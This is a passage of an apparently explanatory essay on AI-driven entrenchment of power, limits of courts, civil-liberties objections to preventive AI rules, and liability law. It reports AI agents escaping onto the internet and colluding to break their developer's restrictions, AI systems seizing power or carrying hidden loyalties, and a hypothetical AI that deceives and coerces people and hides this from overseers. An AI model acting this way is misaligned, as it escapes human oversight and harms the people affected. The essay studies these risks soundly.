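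Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours combines these economic pressures with deliberate power grabs. Hadshar adds that people may lose the ability to see what is happening because they rely on AI advisers that favor the companies that built them. She also considers whether one country or company could outgrow everyone else. No country now produces more than a quarter of world output. A country that started with a quarter and doubled relative to the rest of the world every year would pass 99 percent in the ninth year. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, and Hadshar calls such routes quite speculative.

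Courts could probably do little about most of this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how such risks might unfold, emphasizes that gradual loss of control does not come from a single agent or lead to a single defining event. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software suffers a real loss, but her employer has usually done nothing unlawful. A voter whose government no longer depends on her taxes still has the same ballot. If she sued over her loss of influence, a US court would probably find that she lacked standing, because she shares the complaint with everyone else. Judges could still hear narrower cases, such as a challenge to an unlawful merger, but they could not make the economy depend on people again.

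Keeping the right to vote might not be enough to prevent entrenchment. Qureshi asked Hadshar why people would give up political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar replied that she did not expect Americans to lose the vote. She imagined elections continuing while party insiders used biased AI to help choose the candidates, who then competed to offer the best state handouts, and a small group decided foreign policy and investment.

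Hadshar's scenario is a plausible account of a weak democracy, but it becomes lock-in only if control over candidates and information has made the vote useless. A majority that can still remove its government has a workable way to change course.

The slower route also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a long time, legislatures would have time to redistribute the gains, and employers would still need people's work.

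### Why the result could last

To assess whether a government could become permanent, Finnveden and colleagues examine what has brought governments down in the past. Some fell to foreign powers, like the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies defeated it. Foreign examples can also weaken a regime without an invasion. They cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier people elsewhere. Leaders also die and their successors change course, new technologies favor new values, and supporters rebel. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world government with AI staff could escape most of these dangers. It would have no foreign rivals, its staff would not age, and they would not rebel if its designers had given them the right goals.

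Such a government would also have to preserve its original purpose. A written constitution records only a little of what its founders thought, so later generations argue about how it applies to things they never imagined. An AI system could learn the founders' views in great detail and apply them to each new case. The government could protect the record of those views by keeping copies in many places.

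Copies also guard against small errors. Suppose each copy of a stored instruction has a one in 100 chance of containing an error. If the government follows the majority of three copies, the chance of a wrong result falls to about one in 3,400, and with five copies to about one in 100,000. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a similar method for decisions, in which many AI systems judge a question independently and the majority decides. The government could also consult a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no later experiences that could change its values.

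The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. Faults in computers on different continents are probably independent, but errors of judgment may not be. Kolt warns that AI agents running on the same model can share its flaws and fail together. If experience shifted the values of every copy in the same direction, a vote among them would not reveal the shift. A fresh copy might reveal it, if that copy understood the new situation well enough to judge.

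Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a government could preserve information and, once dominant, suppress challengers. They are less certain that anyone can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from changing.

They also claim only that such a government is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. Their claim that it could last millions of years assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, names lock-in as a weak point in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy."

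Critics can also point out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both fell. In the Qureshi interview, Hadshar responds that other powers conquered Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, whereas a single global power would have no rivals. She adds that several surviving powers might use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, though she is not sure the technology could do this.

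Her answer is convincing for a regime that controls all or nearly all of the world. It gives less reason to think one country's dictatorship would be permanent, since a government with loyal AI police could still lose a war or fall far behind its neighbors. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found that, if nobody aged, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. If that is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age, and loyal security forces would do more than immortality to keep them in office.

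The case for early protection holds even for a regime that lasts only fifty years, because it will outlive many of the people it harms and most of the witnesses and records a later court would need. A million-year regime would be vastly worse, but a plaintiff would be equally unable to sue under either.

### Whom a court could still reach

A court's ability to intervene depends on whether a state, a developer or an AI system is entrenching itself.

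A government that wants to entrench itself has to begin with official acts that judges can review, such as dismissing civil servants, signing contracts for AI systems and changing the chain of command. A court can set these acts aside as long as key officials obey it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first. Some officials resign, and the judges, under pressure from the president, let the plan go ahead. The last useful lawsuit in that country would have looked like a dispute about staffing or procurement, so a judge could easily have missed how much depended on it.

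After entrenchment, going to court becomes harder even for people with a good case. Kolt describes "perfect enforcement," in which AI systems detect and penalize every breach of the law, however small. Someone challenging an unjust law could face a penalty before the challenge reached a judge.

The law may be able to reach a developer for longer, provided the government doesn't depend on it. A judge can order a company to hand over documents or stop using a system, and the state can seize the company's assets if it refuses. But a hidden loyalty is harder to discover in time, and because it harms nobody until someone uses it, there may be no victim to bring a case. Competition law can act earlier, by restraining a company that has become too dominant, but it can still act too late. Forethought imagines a government trying to break up an AI company that has already built a vast industrial base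 run by robots, and the chief executive responding by overthrowing the government. Court orders against a company stop working once it has more force than the state, or once the state's police and army run on systems the company secretly controls.

AI systems that entrench themselves are even harder to hold legally accountable. They have no legal personality, so a court cannot treat one as a defendant as it would a person or a corporation. Kolt discusses penalties applied directly to an AI agent, such as confiscating its assets or destroying it, and finds three problems. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them money, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and the threat may not deter an agent whose motives differ from ours.

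For now, a judge can give orders to the people who own an AI system and the computers it runs on, but this works only while those people can still control the system. If AI systems took power for themselves, a court would have nobody to give orders to. Finnveden and colleagues note that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, the alternative to a stable human regime may be permanent rule by AI systems whose goals nobody intended.

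### Acting in time

Even if all four premises are true, safeguards adopted early might not work. A leader who wants to seize power may first remove the rules against it, and the Forethought paper acknowledges that many of its proposed measures could be removed this way. It argues that some would be hard for one person to undo. A government cannot by itself change the terms on which a company supplies it with AI, and other powerful people would lose out if a leader abolished transparency rules. Some leaders might also try to seize power only if it were easy, so even a removable safeguard could prevent many attempts.

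These replies are reasonable where other people still have power. But a president who could ruin a supplier might well get the contract changed, which is a reason to adopt the rules early, while the supplier can still refuse. Limits are also easier to agree on while nobody knows who will be able to seize power, because even today's leaders have reason to fear that it will be a rival.

One objection to Hadshar's view, set out by 80,000 Hours, is that institutions might adapt without special effort. People who have power now, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it, and ordinary regulation may spread the gains from AI and prevent the worst abuses. Worries about AI misbehaving could slow its use and deter a would-be dictator who feared that the systems might turn on their user. Some countries have restored independent courts after a ruling party captured them.

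Hadshar replies mainly that AI could advance too quickly for checks and balances to keep up, since these developed over centuries among people working at human pace. A war or mass unemployment might distract the public, and many of today's elite might be growing too rich to object.

Much of this disagreement is about when to act. If a legislature acts before any misuse to limit how much of the army's AI one person can command, it is both adapting and taking precautions. Those who trust institutions to adapt would wait for clearer signs of danger, while those who fear lock-in expect the signs to be ambiguous until it is too late. Neither side can settle this from history, because no government has yet been able to replace most of its staff with machines. How much a society should give up to protect itself against a danger of unknown probability is a separate question.

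Early action suits gradual disempowerment less well. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it. A rule about military command would do little to protect a population that had lost its economic value. *Dimensional Characterization* suggests that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's material needs, which a government would have to keep doing for decades.

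Attempts at prevention can also make matters worse. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, but for now advises most people to keep it in mind rather than work on it directly. Publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do so before someone else does.

A measure that restrains one group that might entrench itself may strengthen another. Government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for an executive to take over the state, but could make it easier for officials to misuse the companies' systems. Even an audit for hidden loyalties could stop a well-meaning company from using one to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them, Hadshar told Qureshi. When Qureshi asked whether it would be safer for governments or companies to have too much power, if one of them had to,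 Hadshar said there was no robust answer.

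## The civil-liberties case against broad preventive powers

Civil-liberties critics are alarmed by broad preventive powers, which let officials act on a forecast of harm. They accept some rules that apply before harm occurs, and most would defend the search warrant. But if nobody can tell whether governments or companies are the safer holders of too much power, a law that strengthens one to restrain the other is a gamble, and these critics think it is usually a bad one. Rights lawyers and libertarians make this case, as do some writers who are frightened of AI.

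### Three proposals

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the destruction of cities.

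Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals before they act and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

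To show how much surveillance prevention might require, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones feed AI software that alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that if the tags cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

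Bostrom claims only to have found a reason in favor of stronger policing and global governance, and he does not say whether it outweighs the costs. He warns that surveillance through the tags could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and that the capture of a world government could end political progress permanently. Critics who say he recommends the Panopticon misread him, although his summary for policymakers does conclude that a general defense against mass destruction that is easy to cause would need real-time surveillance of the whole world.

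Controlling computing power is more practical. Developers train the most capable AI on huge numbers of specialized chips. Few companies make these chips, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. An authority could register the chips, make cloud companies identify their largest customers, and require permission for training runs above a certain size. According to the British magazine New Humanist, researchers from universities, civil society and industry proposed a worldwide system of this kind in a 2024 report.

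In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, but Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the session starting in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

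### Who decides what counts as catastrophic

Unlike a law against burglary, which describes an act, a law against catastrophic risk describes something that might happen, so an official has to decide which systems might cause it.

The sponsors of the Sanders bill narrowed their description of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary of their plan, included any AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. A zealous official could have applied that description to chatbots already on sale, which translate, summarize and write code at least as well as most people. The sponsors' September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that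 exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

The sponsors also narrowed their examples of disempowerment, from "overthrowing or undermining" the US government in the first summary to only overthrowing it in the later one. Governments often accuse newspapers and protesters of undermining them, so the change removed an obvious opening for abuse.

Even the narrower version leaves much to judgment. Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvement across enough abilities becomes unacceptable.

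Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in a 2026 essay that vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" would give authoritarians a weapon, because a future leader could stretch them to cover almost anything. An official might call a model manipulative for telling users that the government's tariffs were a mistake, or a security threat for refusing to help with mass surveillance.

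In an October 2026 piece for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kevin Frazier worries about powers that governors already have. Many US states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and these laws often define a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. In many states, a governor who declares a disaster can suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

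Frazier accepts that a real AI emergency could happen. He had just attended a conference where employees of leading AI companies described several possibilities, including attacks that shut down hospital systems. But he worries that alarm about the future will make it normal for officials to claim emergency powers before any emergency occurs. A governor who acted on such alarm might meet little resistance. In a poll Frazier cites, 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 percent thought it significantly or moderately likely. He would require independent findings and short time limits for emergency powers.

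Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech that December. A second article from the Cato Institute acknowledges that he was not invoking any legal power, but argues that using the phrase now could make people slower to believe a warning about an actual emergency.

Prevention advocates can reply that vagueness is a drafting fault that a legislature can correct. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) limits the term "catastrophic risk" to certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. US courts can also strike down a criminal law that fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and a law with a 20-year sentence would invite that challenge.

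The reply works fairly well where judges are independent. But California's numbers specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. An official who wants to restrict a company can still exaggerate the likelihood, and the evidence to contradict him may not be available for years.

### Watching chips, laboratories and users

A rule against unlicensed training works only if someone can find the people who break it. Supporters of strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. Large quantities of uranium are mainly useful for making bombs and electricity. An inspector can account for the fuel at a power station without knowing how anyone uses the electricity.

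AI chips are general-purpose. The same chips can schedule operations for a hospital or train a dangerous model, so an inspector has to learn something about the work to tell the two apart. No known technique reveals the dangerous uses while keeping everything else private.

A preventive authority would probably need more information over time, too. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. An authority that began by inspecting a few giant data centers would have to keep lowering its computing threshold to block the same capability, until it was inspecting universities and small companies. If it also wanted to prevent misuse of finished models, it would need to know what people asked them. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a company cannot search for would-be terrorists without searching everyone's conversations.

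The investor Peter Thiel derided the 2024 report as a blueprint for totalitarianism that could lead to the monitoring of every keystroke. New Humanist notes that he has invested in AI companies and says the charge sounds hyperbolic. It also quotes the report's own warning that such controls could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes."

The best reply to the civil-liberties case is that a narrow control needn't become a broad one. Requiring a dozen companies to report their largest training runs tells the government nothing about people's private lives. A crude rule may even intrude less than a subtle one. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The halt could be very costly, but inspectors could enforce much of it by looking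 at building sites.

Bostrom also lists partial measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials. For broader surveillance, he suggests a system that works only with permission from several independent parties and shows each decision-maker only the information she legitimately needs. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

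Narrow reporting requirements are a convincing answer to the civil-liberties objection as long as dangerous AI requires enormous data centers. They would not stop a dangerous system that one person could build at home, and Bostrom acknowledges that his partial measures cover only some cases. The critics are therefore right about the harm complete prevention would do to civil liberties, although few governments are proposing to go that far.

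### Licenses for friends and incumbents

Getting permission to release a product costs money. A large developer can hire lawyers and testers, but a university group may give up. The second Cato Institute article adds that requiring government approval would limit inventors to what bureaucrats can imagine and rule out the best outcomes along with the worst.

Reported lobbying by large companies against AI regulation weakens the objection that licensing simply protects them. New Humanist reports that OpenAI and industry groups helped defeat a California safety bill in 2024, and that lobbying by technology companies weakened an EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. Some companies, including Anthropic, do favor more regulation. The Sanders bill would hit the leading companies hardest at first, because it would halt their most advanced work. But the lobbying does not refute the objection,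 because companies may also fight a rule that later helps them by driving out smaller rivals.

A more serious danger is that officials could refuse permission to people they dislike. Under the Sanders bill, approval would come from a cabinet department, and a president can ordinarily dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The department's first secretary might share that view rather than the bill's purpose, and could approve a friendly company's submissions with little scrutiny while repeatedly finding fault with those of a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the president.

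Supporters of licensing can point out that a company refused a license has most of what a plaintiff needs, because it knows about the decision, can show a loss and can afford a lawyer. Congress could require written reasons, set a deadline and let a court overrule the department.

These protections would help a company that was willing to fight, but many would prefer to avoid the delay. If a developer suspects that its model's answers about the president are holding up approval, it can make those answers more polite and get its license that month. It then has no refusal to challenge, and its users never learn why the answers changed.

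### Prior restraint and *Bernstein*

That kind of quiet pressure is one reason US courts rarely allow prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication rather than a penalty afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court barred Minnesota from shutting down a newspaper as a public nuisance, though the publisher could still be punished for libel. A censor can silence a writer by delaying approval as well as by refusing it, and the public cannot judge an article it never sees. The Court allowed exceptions, such as a wartime ban on printing the sailing dates of troopships.

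*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* briefly extended this protection to some software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a license because export law treated encryption as a munition. He sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

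In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, allowed them to delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and left applicants without meaningful judicial review.

The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive or decide whether the Constitution protects object code, the form that machines run and people seldom read. The court withdrew the ruling a few months later so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but the government then relaxed its encryption rules, so the larger group never decided the question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source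 code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

An authority that made researchers get approval before publishing a new training method would directly conflict with these precedents. The approvals in the Sanders bill are harder to challenge on this ground, because a trained model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody reads for their ideas, and a training run looks more like an industrial process than a publication. A developer could argue that officials who block a model are also keeping its output from the public, but US courts have not settled how far that argument applies.

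Prevention advocates reply, more fundamentally, that punishing someone after publication makes sense only if society survives the publication. A federal judge reasoned this way in 1979 when he stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. He reasonably feared that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. But his order failed to keep the secret. The government abandoned the case within months, after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine printed the article. Howard Morland, who wrote it, argued, in a passage Bostrom quotes, that letting a few experts put topics off limits helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual.

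### Restricting before there is proof

Someone wrongly accused of benefit fraud can bring payslips to a hearing, but a mistaken preventive restriction may have no identifiable victim. Suppose a department spends three years holding back a model that chemists would have used to find a cancer drug. The patients who die in those years don't know that the drug was possible, and no court would hear a claim from their families.

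Preventive detention harms people who can't disprove the accusation against them, because it concerns something they have not done yet. Bostrom describes a frightened government that jails people whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 percent chance that they will try to destroy a city. Of the prisoners just above that threshold, about 99 in 100 would never have tried. Bostrom is predicting what governments might attempt, and he expects strong public support for something like it after the loss of a few great cities.

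The second Cato article lists earlier fears that came to little, including Y2K, the worry that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, and the possible effects of releasing GPT-2, a language model that now looks basic. Both examples are weaker evidence against prevention than they first appear. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before 2000, so nobody knows how much would have failed without the repairs. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019 and then released it, and the delay did the public very little harm. Caution does little harm when the people who impose it are willing to change their minds, and a permanent ban like the one Sanders wants would make changing course much harder.

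Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base drastic policies on it. They would invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, they would counter AI-written phishing emails by improving email filters and browsers instead of trying to keep language models away from criminals.

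They also argue that confining AI to a few approved developers makes society more fragile. A flaw in one widely used model would affect everyone who relied on it, and if a restricted model leaked, people would have little practice defending themselves. Broad limits on research could do similar harm in biology, where the same work may lead to both a new pathogen and the vaccine against it.

Some critics doubt that the danger is as great as Bostrom's hypothesis implies. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is probably true, but it does little to refute Bostrom's argument, which requires only one such person in a million.

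Prevention advocates answer that a society can't always recover from a disaster and then learn from it. Bostrom notes that a sophisticated surveillance system would take years to build, while a catastrophe might come with only hours or days of warning. Some dangers are also hard to notice. In July 2026 the public learned that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had gotten onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Advocates of resilience could reply that the damage was limited and that investigators later recovered the agents' messages.

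Resilience seems the better approach to phishing and most other crime, because defenders can learn from each attack. It is much less reassuring as protection against a seizure of power, because a society recovers from bad government through its courts, elections and press, which a new regime would try to disable first.

### When the protector becomes the danger

A body strong enough to stop others from entrenching themselves might also be strong enough to entrench itself. Bostrom considers a partial solution in which a government builds a surveillance system but leaves it largely unused until an emergency. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined a law requiring cameras in every home, which officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took office. Bostrom calls such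 a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it on.

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe make the same argument against strict worldwide control of chips. Whoever ran the controls would decide who could use the main input to a very powerful technology, and would have inspectors everywhere to enforce the decision. A regime created to prevent lock-in could end up causing it, especially at a time when elected leaders in several countries are weakening their courts. They may still support modest export controls and customer checks. They deny only that slowing AI through strict worldwide controls is obviously safer than letting it continue.

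The Sanders bill raises the problem on a smaller scale. Its department would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Its inspectors would almost certainly need access to the most dangerous systems in the country. In a corrupt government, those inspectors would have the exclusive access that Forethought lists among the conditions for a coup.

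The sponsors' release describes a ban on any "person or entity" developing superintelligence, but does not mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. US courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise. A ban that applied only to private developers would not stop a president from developing superintelligence for the army. The pause also has no fixed end. It would last until the department had its rules in place, so a president could prolong it by delaying them or end it early by adopting weak ones. New Humanist has a milder complaint about the EU's AI Act, which is that it requires periodic reviews but has no expiry date to force lawmakers to reconsider it.

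Sanders replies that doing nothing leaves power with the companies. In his December speech he said that people who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust the decency and honesty of the multibillionaires who own the companies. His office says Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause under certain conditions, and in early September it complained that none had taken meaningful steps to do so. Common Dreams reports that by the time of the speech, Anthropic's chief executive had announced a halt to work on the company's most advanced models. That was a real restraint, but a company that stops voluntarily can start again whenever it likes, and neither voters nor judges have a say.

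Bostrom replies that frightened governments would build controls in a hurry after a disaster, so a carefully limited system designed in calmer times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by making a harsher one unnecessary. He offers this only as a possibility, and it depends on a frightened public being satisfied with the limited system. The government could just as easily keep the cameras and remove the limits on their use.

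A licensing statute would help an autocrat even if, as prevention advocates can also argue, he doesn't need a safety law. He could harass an AI company through tax audits or government contracts, or ignore the law. But the statute would give him trained inspectors and a list of who owns the chips. It would also give officials a lawful reason to carry out orders they might otherwise have refused.

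The point about unchecked companies is a persuasive case against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that officials need discretion over who may build AI. A legislature could forbid any one person to command all of the army's AI systems, or require every developer to publish its safety tests, without giving any official the power to deny a license. Rules like these leave officials less room to choose their targets, so much of the civil-liberties case does not apply to them. Someone would still have to inspect the army's software to check that its commanders were obeying the rule, and the army would have strong reasons to call that software secret.

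## When liability after the fact is not enough

A rule about who may command the army's AI systems restrains people who have not yet harmed anyone. Economists who study law have long asked when such rules are worth having, and when the threat of a lawsuit would work as well. They mostly had accidents in mind, such as fires and oil spills. Their work explains why liability sometimes fails to make people careful, and some of those reasons apply even more strongly to lock-in.

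### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for the harm they cause with making them follow safety rules in advance. He identified four factors that should decide between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

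The company that might cause harm often knows the most about the risk. A chemical company understands its own valves better than an inspector does, and liability leaves it free to find the cheapest way to stop a leak. AI developers have a similar advantage over officials, although nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Liability can also cost less to administer than regulation because courts get involved only after someone is harmed, as Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents*. But lawsuits are expensive, and he cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

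Regulation works better than liability when the injurer could escape a lawsuit. Suppose a thief uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's, so the developer has little reason to fear that she will sue. The example comes from van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

Courts can partly correct for this by raising damages. If only one victim in four manages to sue, an award of four times the harm gives the injurer the same reason to be careful as four ordinary awards would. But a larger award has no effect on an injurer who has run out of money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, therefore treat injurers who escape suit and injurers who cannot pay as two separate problems, which earlier writers had treated as one. Lawyers call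 a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay damages or is beyond the reach of the court that awards them. An entrenched government may be judgment-proof even if it has plenty of money, because nobody can make it pay.

Shavell concluded that liability works well for most everyday accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment usually need direct regulation as well. His second paper of that year, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak when injurers expect to escape suit or go bankrupt.

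### The judgment-proof problem

A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent that harm, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Suppose a company has assets of $10 million, and its plant has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. A $3 million precaution would remove the risk. It would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth its cost to society. But a court can take no more than the company owns, so without the precaution the company expects to lose only 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million. It won't spend $3 million to avoid that.

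If the firm had more than $30 million in assets, it would buy the precaution, because it would expect to lose more than the precaution costs. It would not need $100 million in assets to have that incentive.

A company's incentive to take precautions also depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Under a negligence rule, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the precaution only halved the risk, from 10 percent to 5. It would still be worth its $3 million price, since it would save society $5 million on average. A strictly liable company would need more than $60 million in assets before it had a financial reason to buy it. Under negligence, a company that took the precaution would owe nothing if an accident happened anyway, so $30 million would be enough. But a careful company can then ignore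 the harm it still causes, so it may build more plants than it should.

The company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full coverage would cost about $10 million, mostly to pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. The law could require the company to buy coverage. If the insurer could then confirm that the company had removed the risk, it could cut the premium to almost nothing, and the company would spend $3 million to get that discount. If the insurer could not check, it would have to charge the same premium either way. The company would then have even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because its own assets would no longer be at stake.

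A legislature could instead require anyone running such a plant to have at least $100 million in assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that rules like this can wrongly keep out firms with few assets. The hypothetical company could easily afford the precaution, but this rule would force it to close.

Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the developer and the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay it. Several start-ups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025 although it was losing billions a year. A valuation depends on investors'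 expectations, and an AI disaster could wipe out much of it just as the claims arrived.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, was surprised to conclude that unpaid damages were not the AI industry's main problem. He gives more weight to competition for customers, overconfident founders, and rivals benefiting from safety research they didn't pay for.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that rare disasters costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more could come to account for most of the expected loss from AI agents. Every company is judgment-proof against losses that large. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that no single state could remedy the worst cross-border harms. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping liability at the insurance available to the industry, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025)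 observe in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

### Weil's charge for near misses

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, describes harms that no court could compensate, including human extinction, the deaths of a million people, and any disruption severe enough to stop the legal system from functioning. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

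In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. One hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

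This award charges the developer for the whole risk only if a near miss was certain to happen and lead to a successful lawsuit. If the chance of that was one in five, the award would have to be $10 billion to have the same effect on the developer's decision to release the system. In the AXRP interview, Weil puts the upper limit of current insurance policies at about that figure. If the chance was one in a hundred, the award would have to be $200 billion. Many developers couldn't pay that, so the proposal would run into the judgment-proof problem it was meant to solve. Weil accepts that his approach doesn't work well if such near misses are unlikely.

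US courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. They are also wary of punitive awards many times larger than the compensation, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement and that some precedents support high ratios. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for example, the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. A legislature can't override the Court's reading of due process, so Weil's proposal would need judges to follow *TXO*.

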